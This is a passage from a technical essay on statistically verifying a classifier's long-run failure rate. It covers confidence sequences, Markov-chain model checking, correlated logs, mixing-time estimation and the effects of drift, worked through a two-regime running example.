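With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval is correct, so the analyst can stop at any time, for any reason. The analyst can also use the intersection of all the intervals so far.

One way to get guarantees of this kind is to choose checkpoints in advance and divide the allowed error among them. With checks after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 draws and so on, the i-th check could use a share 6/(π²i²) of a 5% allowance, which gives 3.04%, then 0.76%, then 0.34%. The shares never total more than 5%, however many checks follow. The guarantee holds at every checkpoint, but the method gives no new interval between checkpoints.

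The schedule matters. Suppose the analyst instead checks every 1,000 draws and halves the allowance each time. The Hoeffding margin at check i is then

√((ln 40 + i·ln 2) / (2,000·i)),

which never falls below 1.86 percentage points, however long the simulation runs. Kueffner and colleagues prove that evenly spaced checks with an exponentially shrinking allowance always have this defect.

The betting test described earlier gives an interval after every draw if the gambler bets separately against each candidate failure rate q. Before each draw, the gambler predicts the chance of failure using only earlier draws. The draw then multiplies the gambler's wealth in the bet against q by the outcome's predicted probability divided by its probability under q. The confidence sequence consists of all rates q against which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance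 that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

The drawback of being free to stop at any time depends on how the gambler bets. A gambler who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 984 draws without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%. One who stakes everything on there being no failures needs only 299, the same as the planned test, but goes bankrupt at the first failure. If the observed failure rate stays near 0.636%, the first gambler rules out 1% after about 12,000 draws, compared with about 2,900 for a single planned Clopper–Pearson interval.

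Another method, stitching, divides the allowed error probability among periods of exponentially increasing length and applies Ville's inequality within each. Its margin shrinks like √(log log t / t), the best possible rate for a guarantee that holds at all times.

Kueffner and colleagues tested these methods on Markov decision processes, where the task was to find the highest probability of reaching a goal. On average, their best new method needed 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method did best on each model, while their corrected version of the only earlier sound approach needed 50 times as many. The old three-step procedure needed only 5.9 times as many when it used Clopper–Pearson intervals and an inverse-square schedule, so confidence sequences account for only part of the gain.

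### Long-run properties, which no finite run decides

So far the simulator has supplied items in their long-run proportions. A real simulator starts somewhere, and no finite run shows what proportions it will settle into. Suppose each item has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering a permanent fault with a 5% error rate. The long-run rate is then 5% on almost every path, yet ten million simulated items would reveal the fault only 1% of the time. Because finite samples can never rule out such a transition, a guarantee needs some knowledge of the chain. Daca and colleagues compare methods by the knowledge they use:

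- a bound on the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which shows how quickly the chain forgets its starting state
- the transition graph, which shows what moves are possible but not how likely they are
- a lower bound on the smallest positive transition probability, p_min.

In the running example, the second eigenvalue is 1 − 0.001 − 0.01 = 0.989. Each item multiplies the remaining influence of the starting regime by this number. A run that starts in the ordinary regime has a failure probability within 0.01 points of the long-run rate after 342 items, so we could simulate 342 items, record whether the next decision fails, and start again. If both regimes lasted a hundred times as long, the eigenvalue would be 0.99989 and we would need to simulate about 34,000 items before recording each decision.

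The eigenvalue determines the mixing time up to a factor that depends on the chain, but Daca and colleagues note that computing it is as hard as the verification problem. Guessing the eigenvalue is risky. For example, one method ends each run at random with a small probability per step, and is correct only if that probability is small enough for the chain's eigenvalue. In experiments, Daca and colleagues found that a probability of 0.001 gave a wrong answer on a chain with only 41 states.

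The transition graph shows when a run can stop without affecting the result. In the deployment with a trial phase, a run can stop as soon as it enters either the running example or the permanent fault, because it can never leave either one. These runs last 100 items on average, and 1,000 of them would estimate the 10% share of faulty deployments to within about 2 percentage points.

This works whenever a run is certain to end in a state that settles the question. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) equates this condition with decisiveness, a property of every finite Markov chain. A model whose backlog of unreviewed items can grow without limit may lack it. If the backlog tends to grow, a run waiting for it to clear may continue forever, with clearance always possible but less and less likely.

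### Detecting a bottom component during a run

The algorithm by Daca and colleagues requires only p_min. It looks for a set of visited states that the run seems unable to leave. Each candidate is a bottom component of the graph of transitions seen so far. If the candidate is not a real bottom component, at least one of its states has an exit with probability p_min or more. The chance of visiting that state k times without taking the exit is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ.

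A run may produce many false candidates before the real one, so the algorithm demands more evidence for each new candidate. For the i-th it requires

kᵢ = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p_min))

visits to every state in the set, counted from the moment the set became a candidate. This limits the chance of wrongly accepting candidate i to δ/2ⁱ, and the total over all candidates to δ.

Take the trial-phase deployment with one state per regime, so that p_min = 0.001, and set δ = 1%. A typical run goes as follows:

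1. The trial state becomes the first candidate, which requires 5,296 visits. The run leaves after about 100.
2. The ordinary regime becomes the second, which requires 5,989 visits. The run usually leaves after about 1,000, but there is a 0.25% chance that it stays long enough for the algorithm to accept the regime by mistake.
3. The degraded regime becomes the third, which requires 6,682 visits. The run leaves after about 100.
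4. Back in the ordinary regime, the run has now seen switches in both directions, and the two regimes together become the fourth candidate. Each needs 7,375 visits. Since only one item in 11 is degraded, this takes about 81,000 items.

The algorithm then stops the run and reports the component. A run that enters the permanent fault instead stops after about 6,000 items there.

The benefit is largest when bottom components are small and runs reach them quickly. On a model of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 569,000 states, the method checked a reachability property in 5 seconds, while PRISM's exact calculation exceeded the 15-minute limit. On a self-stabilisation protocol with one bottom component of 42 states and a p_min of less than one in a million, the method took 570 seconds and PRISM took 1.4 seconds.

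For a classifier, the weak point is the need to know p_min. Someone who writes the simulator can get it from the code, but for real traffic they would have to know that no relevant change of regime is rarer than, say, one in a million items.

### Perfect simulation for the S operator

Once a component is identified, its error rate must still be estimated. If the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, perfect simulation can draw a state exactly from the stationary distribution, without guessing how long the chain takes to settle. Propp and Wilson's method runs a copy of the chain from every possible state, starting at some time in the past and using the same random numbers for all copies. If the copies have all merged by time 0, the starting state no longer matters, and their common state at time 0 is an exact stationary draw. If they have not merged, the algorithm starts further back and reuses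 the same random numbers for the steps it has already simulated.

In the running example, both copies use the same random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each item. The copy in the ordinary regime switches if U > 0.999, and the copy in the degraded regime switches back if U ≤ 0.01. The copies therefore merge into the ordinary regime when U ≤ 0.01 and into the degraded one when U > 0.999. The probability of merging is 0.011 per item, so merging takes about 91 items on average. The copies merge into the ordinary regime 10/11 of the time, which matches that regime's long-run share of items.

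In 2009, El Rabih and Pekergin proposed checking the steady-state operator S by applying a hypothesis test to such draws. In *Steady-state property verification*, El Rabih, Gorgo and colleagues compare the tool Ψ², which implements this approach, with PRISM's numerical calculation. One of their models has four queues in a row, and the requirement is that the last be full at most 0.1% of the time.

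| States in the model | PRISM's calculation | Perfect simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 0.02 s | 1.2 s |
| 1.04 million | 236 s | 6.3 s |
| 10.5 million | 8,716 s | 10.2 s |
| 100 million | Out of memory | 15 s |

These simulations used an indifference region of ±0.025 points. With a region one fifth as wide, simulating the model with 10.5 million states took about 26 times as long, because the number of draws grows with the inverse square of the width.

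Simulating a copy from each of 100 million states would be impractical. But the queues are monotone, meaning that the same event never reverses the order of a fuller and an emptier system. Simulating only the fullest and the emptiest copies is therefore enough, since every other copy stays between them. For models without this property, the tool uses bounding functions instead. In either case, the user must be able to choose the simulator's starting state and replay its random numbers, which is impossible with real traffic.

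### Estimating a long-run average from observed transitions

The error rate is also a mean payoff, and Daca and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case. After identifying a bottom component C with |C| states, it keeps simulating until every transition probability within C is known to within ξ, then calculates the average from the estimated chain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the result is at most

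(1 + ξ/p_min)^(2|C|) − 1.

This bound is very loose because it holds for every chain with the same |C| and p_min. To estimate the running example's error rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, ξ would have to be about 0.00000025. The algorithm would then require 46 trillion visits to each regime, even if the failure probabilities in both were already known. Daca and colleagues' experiments aimed for an interval 0.22 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too wide to check a 1% bound.

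In *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022) carry a confidence interval for each transition probability through the model, as Alasmari and colleagues do, instead of using the general bound. The estimate for a transition that has little effect on the result can then stay imprecise. The algorithm needs only p_min and can report its current limits at any time. But this is one of the six works whose proofs Kueffner and colleagues found flawed, because the algorithm reuses its error allowance when it collects more data.

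Confidence sequences for the individual transitions would fix this. In a Markov chain, successive moves out of a given state are independent draws, so each state can have its own sequence and its own share of the allowed error. Suppose the analyst can see the simulator's current regime but not the switching probabilities. In the earlier calculation, 110,000 items with 100 switches in each direction gave an upper limit of 0.86% on the long-run error rate, valid if the sample size was fixed in advance. With betting-based sequences, the limit is 1.17% after the same data and 0.98% after 220,000 items with 200 switches in each direction. Both of these limits hold even if the analyst checks the results at every step.

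Better statistical methods can further reduce the number of samples needed. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, replace the usual Hoeffding intervals for transition probabilities and allocate none of the error allowance to transitions that cannot affect the answer. In their experiments, this cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100. Their improvements apply to a sample of fixed size, so an analyst who wants to check the results repeatedly as samples accumulate still needs confidence sequences.

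### Which tools can check a steady-state property

Support for the S operator is much weaker in simulation than in exact calculation. PRISM calculates S numerically, but its simulator accepts only the P and R (reward) operators and rejects LTL-style path properties. MODES, the Modest Toolset's simulator, handles only reachability probabilities and expected rewards, according to *Simulation of steady-state properties*, a request in the project's issue tracker to add S. Ψ² works for queueing networks, and the older model checker MRMC estimates steady-state probabilities by simulating bottom components. MultiVeSta also offers steady-state analysis, but its default stopping rule is the repeated Wald interval.

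A PRISM user can approximate the long-run rate by asking for the expected number of failures in the first 10,000 steps and dividing by 10,000. Starting from the ordinary regime, the running example gives 0.632%, close to the true 0.636%. If both regimes last a hundred times as long, the same query gives 0.37%, although the long-run rate has not changed. Simulating more runs would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.37%, because the error comes from the length of each run.

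## When failures are not independent

A simulator can produce as many fresh runs as time allows, so clustered failures don't invalidate the result. A deployed classifier produces only a single log, and clustered failures in it can make the result badly wrong.

The check of P≥0.95[Q^{0..9999}≤0.01 fail] used about 1,900 independent simulated runs, each of which gave a yes or no answer. The test used only these answers, so it was valid however failures clustered within a run.

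In the running example, 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals computed from a single log of 10,000 decisions, treated as independent, contain the true long-run rate only about 56% of the time. If such a log has 64 failures, the interval runs from 0.49% to 0.82%, and the classifier seems to meet the 1% bound comfortably even though the interval is unreliable.

### How much information a correlated log holds

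The correct margin follows from the variance of an average. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome and ρₖ the correlation between outcomes k items apart. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. Among n outcomes there are n variances and, for each distance k, n − k pairs, each of which counts twice. Dividing by n² gives

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

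If outcomes are independent, every ρₖ is zero and the bracket equals 1. If failures tend to follow failures, the bracket is greater than 1. It can also be less than 1, for instance if a human checks the next few items after each failure and prevents another.

Two outcomes in the running example are correlated only because they may share a regime. The degraded regime has a share of 1/11 and the two failure probabilities differ by 0.048, so the failure probability itself has a variance of 1/11 × 10/11 × 0.048² ≈ 0.00019. A fraction 0.989ᵏ of this remains as covariance after k items. The variance of a single outcome is 0.00636 × 0.99364 ≈ 0.00632, so

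ρₖ ≈ 0.030 × 0.989ᵏ.

The correlation between neighbouring items is only 3%, but it takes 63 items to fall by half, and the correlations at all distances add up to 0.030 × 0.989/0.011 ≈ 2.7. The bracket therefore approaches 1 + 2 × 2.7 ≈ 6.4 in a long log. Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. For 10,000 items, the effective sample size is about 1,560.

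The standard deviation of the observed share over 10,000 items is therefore 0.20 percentage points instead of 0.08. For the log with 64 failures, a 95% margin of 0.39 points gives an upper limit of 1.03%, so the log is not enough to show whether the classifier meets the bound. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 points takes about 156,000 items instead of 24,000.

Dependence also changes how often a good classifier has a bad window. In the running example, nearly 5% of 10,000-item windows exceed 1% failures. If failures were independent, fewer than one window in 10,000 would. A normal approximation that accounts for dependence gives between 3% and 4%, which is too low because a few unusually long degraded spells stretch the upper tail.

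An audit of a batch of 100,000 items can only approximate the long-run failure rate. By the same calculation, even if reviewers labelled every item correctly, the batch's failure rate could differ from the long-run rate by about 0.12 percentage points either way.

The factor depends on how long the regimes last. If both lasted a hundred times as long, the long-run error rate and the correlation between neighbouring items would hardly change, but the factor would rise from 6.4 to about 550. A million items would then give as much information as about 1,800 independent ones.

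### Checks that reveal dependence

The simplest check for dependence is to compare the failure rate immediately after a failure with the overall failure rate. In the running example, these are 3.6% and 0.64%. However, a log of 10,000 items would contain on average only about 2.3 adjacent pairs of failures, compared with 0.4 if failures were independent, and counts this small give only weak evidence about whether failures are independent.

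Counting failures in blocks uses more of the evidence. Suppose 100,000 items are split into 100 blocks of 1,000, and the variance of the block counts is divided by their mean. Under independence this ratio is close to 1 and exceeds 1.25 only about 5% of the time. In the running example it is about 5.9. Blocks of 10 items would give only about 1.25, because a degraded spell spreads over many blocks and the ratio leaves out the correlation between them. Calculating the ratio for several block lengths shows roughly how far the dependence extends, because the ratio stops growing once the blocks are much longer than a typical spell.

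An analyst can test whether the order of outcomes matters by shuffling the log, which requires no formula. If the outcomes are independent and equally likely to be failures, every ordering of them has the same probability. The analyst shuffles the log 999 times, recomputes the variance of the block counts each time, and compares the original variance with the shuffled ones. If the original is among the largest 5%, the order matters. This does not establish that the failures are dependent, because independent failures whose rate climbs steadily over the year also make early and late blocks differ.

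A log may pass a test for independence only because it is too short. If the regimes last a hundred times as long as in the running example, there is an 82% chance that 10,000 consecutive items all fall in the ordinary regime. Failures within that regime are independent, so no test on such a log could detect the problem.

### Batch means and regenerative cycles

An analyst who finds dependence can use the method of batch means to estimate the variance of the overall failure rate without modelling the dependence. The analyst cuts the log into long blocks, computes the failure rate in each, and treats those rates as independent observations. The standard error of the overall rate is the standard deviation of the block rates divided by the square root of the number of blocks.

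Splitting 100,000 items from the running example into 20 blocks of 5,000 gives block rates with a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. The 95% margin for the overall rate is then about 0.13 points, close to the 0.125 calculated from the true correlations. Blocks of 100 items would make the margin about 30% too small, because neighbouring blocks often share a regime. Very long blocks leave too few block rates to estimate their spread well.

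Choosing the block length therefore requires some idea of how long the dependence lasts. Much of the work on this problem comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate averages by simulating a long chain. In *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) note that data-based assessments of these methods' accuracy generally have only asymptotic guarantees. Such guarantees hold only in the limit as the log grows, so they don't bound the error for a log of a given length.

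Regenerative cycles avoid the choice of block length. In the running example, a cycle could last from one entry into the ordinary regime to the next. The chain retains nothing from before the entry, so the cycles are independent and follow the same distribution. If cycle i has Lᵢ items and Fᵢ failures, the estimated rate is r = ΣFᵢ / ΣLᵢ, and its standard error is approximately

√(Σ(Fᵢ − r·Lᵢ)²) / ΣLᵢ.

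A log of 110,000 items contains about 100 cycles and gives a margin of about 0.12 points. The method requires knowing when each cycle starts, which can't be determined from outcomes alone because 29% of failures occur in the ordinary regime. Its interval is asymptotic, and it needs many cycles. If regimes lasted a hundred times as long, the same log would contain only one cycle on average.

### Hoeffding bounds for Markov chains

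For a guarantee at a fixed sample size, we need an inequality that covers every chain of a given kind. Hoeffding's inequality, which underlies the Okamoto sample sizes, assumes independence. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, extend it to Markov chains. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a chain that starts in its stationary distribution,

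P(|average − long-run rate| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)).

Here λ limits how much of any deviation from the stationary average can remain after one step. In the running example, λ is the second eigenvalue, 0.989. The required number of items therefore grows by a factor of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = 1.989/0.011, or about 181. An estimate within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 333 million items. After 10,000 items, the margin is 18 percentage points.

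Starting outside the stationary distribution increases the required number of items comparatively little. If a chain starts in a known regime, the right-hand side of the bound is divided by that regime's long-run share. This multiplies it by 1.1 for a launch in the ordinary regime and by 11 for a launch in the degraded regime. The factor of 11 raises the required number of items by about 65%.

The true variance requires 156,000 items, so the bound requires about 2,100 times too many. Nobody can improve the factor of 181 without further assumptions, because Fan and colleagues give a chain that attains it. At each step, this chain stays in its current state with probability λ and otherwise draws a new state from the stationary distribution, under which the two outcome values are equally likely. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, calls this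 the laziest chain with a given λ. The proof represents one step of any other chain with the same λ as two half-steps of the laziest chain, separated by an operation that cannot enlarge a deviation.

For a classifier, the worst case would be one that fails on half of all items and repeats its previous outcome almost every time. The running example differs from it in two ways:

- Failures are rare. The variance of an outcome is 0.0063, whereas the bound allows for 0.25, which accounts for a factor of about 40.
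- The regime persists, but the outcome does not. Neighbouring outcomes have a correlation of 0.03 instead of 0.989, which accounts for a factor of about 28.

The remaining factor of about 2 comes from using an exponential bound in place of the normal distribution.

A Bernstein-type inequality recovers most of the first loss by including the variance of a single outcome. Hsu and colleagues use one by Daniel Paulin in their proofs. In the running example, it requires about 12 million items. It still assumes the correlations are as strong as λ permits.

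### The hidden-Markov monitor

Monitoring is also harder when the monitor records only whether each decision failed, because the sequence of outcomes is not itself a Markov chain. After a correct decision, the chance of a failure still depends on whether there were failures shortly before, since those suggest a degraded regime. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023) give a monitor for this case in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*. The monitor requires that the outcomes come from a Markov chain with hidden states that is irreducible and aperiodic, starts in its stationary distribution, and has a known upper bound τ on its mixing time.

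After each item, the monitor updates the observed share of failures and returns an interval around it. For a property of single items, the margin at confidence 1 − δ is

ε = √(9 τ ln(2/δ) / (2t)),

where t is the number of items so far. Cano and colleagues give the version for properties of n consecutive outcomes, which adds a factor of n² under the root. An interval for the frequency of two failures in a row is therefore about twice as wide.

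The stationary start is a mild condition here because a classifier launched in the ordinary regime comes close to its long-run behaviour within a few hundred items, and the monitor can begin after that. Starting from the degraded regime, the distance to the stationary distribution after k items is 10/11 × 0.989ᵏ. It falls to 1/4, the conventional threshold for mixing time, after about 117 items.

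With τ = 117, the 95% interval after 10 million items is still about ±1.4 percentage points. If the observed share stayed at 0.64%, the interval's upper limit would fall below 1% only after about 147 million items. The margin holds with 95% probability at any single time. If it has to hold at all times at once, the formula of Cano and colleagues gives ±4.4 points after 10 million items. Martingale methods can reduce this extra width.

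| Method | Items for ±0.1 points at 95% confidence | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Treating items as independent (invalid) | 24,000 | Failure rate |
| Normal approximation with the true variance | 156,000 | Failure rate and all correlations |
| Bernstein-type bound | 12 million | Failure rate and λ |
| Hoeffding bound for Markov chains | 333 million | λ |
| Hidden-Markov monitor | 1.9 billion | Bound on the mixing time |

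The experiments by Henzinger and colleagues show how strongly the width of the monitor's interval depends on the mixing-time bound. In one experiment, they used a model of bank lending with 171 hidden states, and a general formula gave a mixing-time bound of 170,590 steps. For each of two groups, the monitor estimated the probability that an applicant belongs to the group and receives a loan, and it tracked the difference between the two probabilities. After 700 million steps the point estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. A margin of 0.1 was projected to take about 4 billion observations. The same margin for the difference between the groups' acceptance rates was projected to take about a trillion, because calculating each rate involves dividing one interval by another, which magnifies the error. An update took less than 50 microseconds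 on average, so computing time was not an obstacle.

In the other experiment, which used a random walk on the corners of a cube, the researchers compared a loose bound on τ of 205 steps with a tight one of 7.45. The margin grows with the square root of τ, so the loose bound makes the interval about five times as wide.

Such caution protects against the error in the two-coin example of Cano and colleagues, where the long-run share of heads is one half. Suppose the process switches coins once every 100,000 tosses on average and starts with the coin that shows heads with probability 0.9. There is a 90% chance that it has not switched after 10,000 tosses. In that case, a monitor that assumes a single fixed coin reports with 95% confidence that the long-run share is between about 0.89 and 0.91.

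More tosses do not make this monitor reliable. After a million tosses, its margin is only 0.14 percentage points, but the observed share still typically lies more than 10 points from one half, so the interval contains the true limit of one half only about 1% of the time. A confidence sequence for independent tosses also fails. After 10,000 tosses, a version from Cano and colleagues gives a range of about 0.87 to 0.93, which excludes one half.

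The two-coin process has a mixing time of about 35,000 tosses. Given this mixing time, the hidden-Markov monitor returns the whole range from 0 to 1 after 10,000 tosses, which is correct but uninformative. It needs 58 million tosses to reach a margin of 0.1.

If a monitor records the regime as well as the outcome, it can calculate the long-run error rate from estimated transition probabilities, as an analyst can with a simulator, without knowing the mixing time. Recording a usable indicator of the regime, such as the traffic source or an attack flag, may help more than collecting a thousand times as many outcomes.

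### Learning the mixing time from the same stream

Everything so far takes λ or the mixing time as given, but someone with only a log would have to estimate it from the log. Hsu and colleagues study this estimation problem for reversible chains, in which each transition occurs as often in the long run as its reverse. Any chain with two regimes is reversible, but one that cycles from ordinary traffic to an attack, then to a recovery phase and back, is not.

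For reversible chains, they show that the spectral gap 1 − λ can be estimated to within a constant factor from about

1 / (gap × share of the rarest state)

observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the two regimes of the running example, this is 1/(0.011 × 1/11) = 1,000. If the states also record the outcome, the rarest is a failure in the ordinary regime, and the figure rises to 50,000.

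The gap then gives lower and upper bounds on the mixing time. For the two regimes, these bounds would be 62 and 344 items if the gap were known exactly. Using the upper bound instead of the true mixing time of 117 items would widen the monitor's interval by about 70%.

For general chains the gap is less informative. A common substitute, which compares one step of the chain with the same step in reverse, can fail completely, giving zero for a chain that mixes quickly. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) gives a three-state example in which state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 either repeats or leads back to state 1.

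They instead estimate the pseudo-spectral gap, which is the best rate of convergence per step when measured over several steps. Their first method needed a number of observations that grew with the inverse cube of this gap. In *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022) reduced this to the inverse of the gap, which matches the reversible case up to logarithmic factors. At a gap of 0.011, the two scalings differ by a factor of about 8,000.

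These sample sizes depend on the unknown gap and on the unknown share of the rarest state, so an evaluator can't use them to decide when to stop collecting data. Hsu and colleagues therefore also construct a confidence interval from the log alone. They estimate each transition probability from counts, with an accuracy that depends only on the number of visits to the state the transition leaves, and then calculate how far errors in these estimates could shift the gap. The interval stays wide if the chain rarely visits some state. But the method takes the list of states as given, so it can't detect a regime missing from that list.

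A simple proof by Hsu and colleagues shows why no estimator can avoid this problem. Consider two chains, each with a common and a rare state. Both move from the common state to the rare one with a probability of one in a million. The first chain then almost always leaves the rare state after one step, while the second stays there with probability 1/2. Their spectral gaps are 1 and about 1/2. The two chains behave identically until they reach the rare state, and a log of 250,000 items that starts in the common state has at least a 75% chance of never reaching it. The same argument holds if the rare state lasts for a million steps.

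If the log shows only outcomes, the theoretical guarantees are even weaker. *Clustering processes* (2010) notes that when an irreducible, aperiodic chain with finitely many hidden states generates the outcomes, the dependence between them falls exponentially with distance, but the rate may be unknown. It also cites a proof that if processes are assumed only to be stationary and ergodic, no procedure can decide, even in the limit, whether two binary sequences come from the same process. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) gives estimates of the dependence at each distance that converge to the true values if those values have a finite sum. The amount of data the estimates need to become accurate varies from one path to another, so they don't provide a margin for a given log. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (2024) assumes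 that dependence declines exponentially in an observed chain and estimates the two parameters of the decline.

### Average mixing time and the rare regime

Corrections based on mixing time allow for the worst starting state, so they are often stricter than necessary for a long log. Counting one usable item per mixing time would reduce the running example's 10,000 items to 85, although their effective sample size is 1,560. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (Judd and Esposito, 2026) also describes the mixing-time penalty as a conservative reduction in effective sample size.

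Wolfer and Alquier (2024), in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, propose averaging over starting states, weighting each by its long-run share. The running example takes 408 items to come within 0.01 of the stationary distribution from the worst start, but 254 by this weighted average. The usual threshold of 1/4 is almost uninformative for the average measure, because the weighted distance is only 0.17 before the chain has taken a step, so the user has to choose a threshold that suits the purpose.

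The average mixing time is also easier to estimate. For a finite chain, the log length that Wolfer and Alquier prove sufficient does not depend on how rare the rarest state is. It still grows in proportion to the worst-case mixing time, which Judd and Esposito prove is unavoidable in general, up to logarithmic factors.

Giving little weight to rare states is risky for an error-rate guarantee, because a rare regime can still break the bound. Suppose the running example has a third regime that begins about once in a million items, lasts 4,000 items on average, and makes every decision fail. It occupies 0.4% of the stream and raises the long-run error rate from 0.64% to 1.03%. The worst-case mixing time rises from 117 to more than 5,000 items, but the average mixing time at a threshold of 0.01 stays in the hundreds because the new regime occupies so little of the stream. A log of 250,000 items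 that starts outside this regime has a 78% chance of missing it. Estimates from a log that misses it would be about 0.64% for the error rate and about 117 items for the mixing time.

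## What drift does to each guarantee

Suppose attacks on the running example become more frequent, and the probability of entering the degraded regime triples from 0.001 to 0.003. The classifier itself is unchanged and still fails on 0.2% of ordinary items and 5% of degraded ones. But ordinary spells now last 333 items on average instead of 1,000, so the degraded share of the stream rises from 1/11 to 3/13, and the long-run error rate becomes

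10/13 × 0.2% + 3/13 × 5% ≈ 1.31%.

The classifier now breaks the 1% bound. The earlier calculation of 0.636% is still correct for a chain with a switching probability of 0.001, but the traffic no longer follows that chain.

Drift changes the limit only if it lasts or keeps returning. If the stream alternated forever between long phases with the old and the new probability, it would meet the bound as long as the new phases made up at most 54% of items.

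A cumulative record is slow to reflect drift. If attacks become more frequent after a million items, the observed failure rate over the whole stream takes roughly another 1.2 million items to reach 1%.

### Why no monitor can bound the limit

A longer record does not solve the problem, because of the impossibility result of Cano and colleagues described earlier. If the failure probability may jump from 0 to 1 at any step, or never, a monitor that has observed only correct decisions must allow for both limits, so its interval must run from 0 to 1 however long the record is.

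A less extreme jump is enough. Suppose we know only that the switching probability in the running example may rise from 0.001 to 0.003 at some unknown step, or never. The rise could come just after the monitor's latest observation. The limit would then be 1.31%, even though all the data so far came from the old chain. A monitor with 95% confidence must therefore include 1.31% in its interval at least 95% of the time, even while the old chain is running, so it can report a long-run rate below 1% at most 5% of the time, however much data it has.

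The result rules out unconditional claims about the long run, but not claims about the past, such as the observed share of failures.

Some claims about a finite future also need no assumptions. Cano and colleagues note that the outcome at step t changes the observed share of failures by at most 1/t. If a classifier has failed on 6,364 of its first million items, the next 3,672 decisions could all be wrong and that share would still be at most 1% over the whole stream. This holds under any drift, but it does not protect the users affected by those decisions.

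Stronger claims require a stated limit on change. Cano and colleagues describe a monitor for a failure probability that starts at an unknown value and changes by a known rule. For example, it might rise by a fixed amount after each failure and fall by a different fixed amount after each success. The monitor subtracts the accumulated change from each outcome, averages the results to estimate the starting value, then adds the change back to estimate the current failure probability. Its margin of error is similar to that for a constant failure probability.

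A monitor's error margin is reliable only if the monitor assumes the right rule for how the failure probability changes. Suppose it assumes no change, but the probability rises by one in 100 million with every item. After a million items, the true value has risen by 1 percentage point and the monitor's estimate by only half a point. The estimate is therefore half a point too low, while the monitor's stated 95% margin is 0.14 points.

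An analyst may know only the maximum speed of drift. If the failure probability changes by at most one in 100 million per item, and failures are otherwise independent, the analyst can estimate the current probability from the failure rate over a window of recent items. A longer window reduces sampling error but includes older items, whose failure probability may have been different. With Hoeffding's inequality, the best window is about 264,000 items long and gives the current failure probability to within 0.40 percentage points at 95% confidence. Further data does not reduce this margin, because the window must drop old items as new ones arrive.

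A claim about the long-run rate needs a bound on how far the stream can drift in total, because a bound on how fast it drifts is not enough. If the failure probability can rise by one in 100 million per item, it could climb from 0.64% to 1% in 364,000 items and then keep rising.

### Exact calculation, simulation and a single stream

An exact calculation assumes that the probabilities in the model match the real stream and will keep matching it. Rerunning the model checker cannot reveal a change in the stream, because it returns 0.636% every time. A traffic log that records the regime can reveal one. The stream used to enter the degraded regime about 10 times in 11,000 items and now enters it about 25 times, far outside the normal variation.

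Other changes do not appear in such a log. If a stricter policy raised the ordinary failure probability from 0.2% to 0.7%, the regimes would switch exactly as before, but the long-run rate would rise to 1.09%, which could be detected only from labelled decisions.

After either kind of drift, it is still true that any stream with the old probabilities has a long-run error rate of 0.636%. The parametric formula stays useful for longer, since substituting a = 0.003 gives the new rate. It becomes obsolete only when the structure changes, for instance when a third regime appears.

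Statistical model checking depends on the simulator in the same way, and a high confidence level can hide the problem. A million draws from the old simulator would give a 95% interval of about 0.62% to 0.65%, roughly half the true rate. The 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between the simulator and the traffic.

Someone has to compare the simulated traffic with the real traffic to find any gap between them, because the simulation alone can't reveal it. The verdict remains valid for the simulator, and if the switching probability is adjustable, the user can change it and repeat the test.

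An estimate from the live stream uses the right source, but it assumes that one process with fixed properties produced the whole log. If the drift begins after a million items and an analyst computes the failure rate over the whole log 200,000 items later, the result is typically about 0.75%, with a 95% margin of about 0.04 percentage points after allowing for dependence. The interval, 0.71% to 0.79%, contains neither the old long-run rate nor the new one.

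Here the failure of the assumption is visible if labels arrive. The interval at one million items would have been about 0.60% to 0.68%, which does not overlap with the later interval. The most recent 200,000 items also have about twice the earlier failure rate. The observed share of 0.75% still correctly describes the past, but it no longer estimates any long-run rate.

### Probabilities that vary within known ranges

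One remedy is to allow for drift in advance with an interval Markov model, which gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) describes the uncertainty as an adversary, or "nature", that chooses the probabilities from the allowed set. If nature can choose again for each item, a bound that holds against all its choices covers every pattern of drift within the ranges.

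The earlier certificate for the running example proved the 1% bound for any a up to 0.0016 and any b of at least 0.008, where a is the probability of entering the degraded regime and b the probability of leaving it. The rise in a to 0.003 is outside this range. If a may vary between 0.001 and 0.003 while b stays at 0.01, the best provable bound is 1.31%. For the same b, the 1% bound holds only if a is at most 0.002.

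These models usually let the probabilities in one state vary independently of those in another, which can make the result too pessimistic. If attacks become twice as frequent but half as long, a rises to 0.002 and b to 0.02, and the long-run rate is still 0.636%. A model with separate ranges of 0.001 to 0.002 for a and 0.01 to 0.02 for b also allows attacks that are twice as frequent but no shorter, so its bound is 1%.

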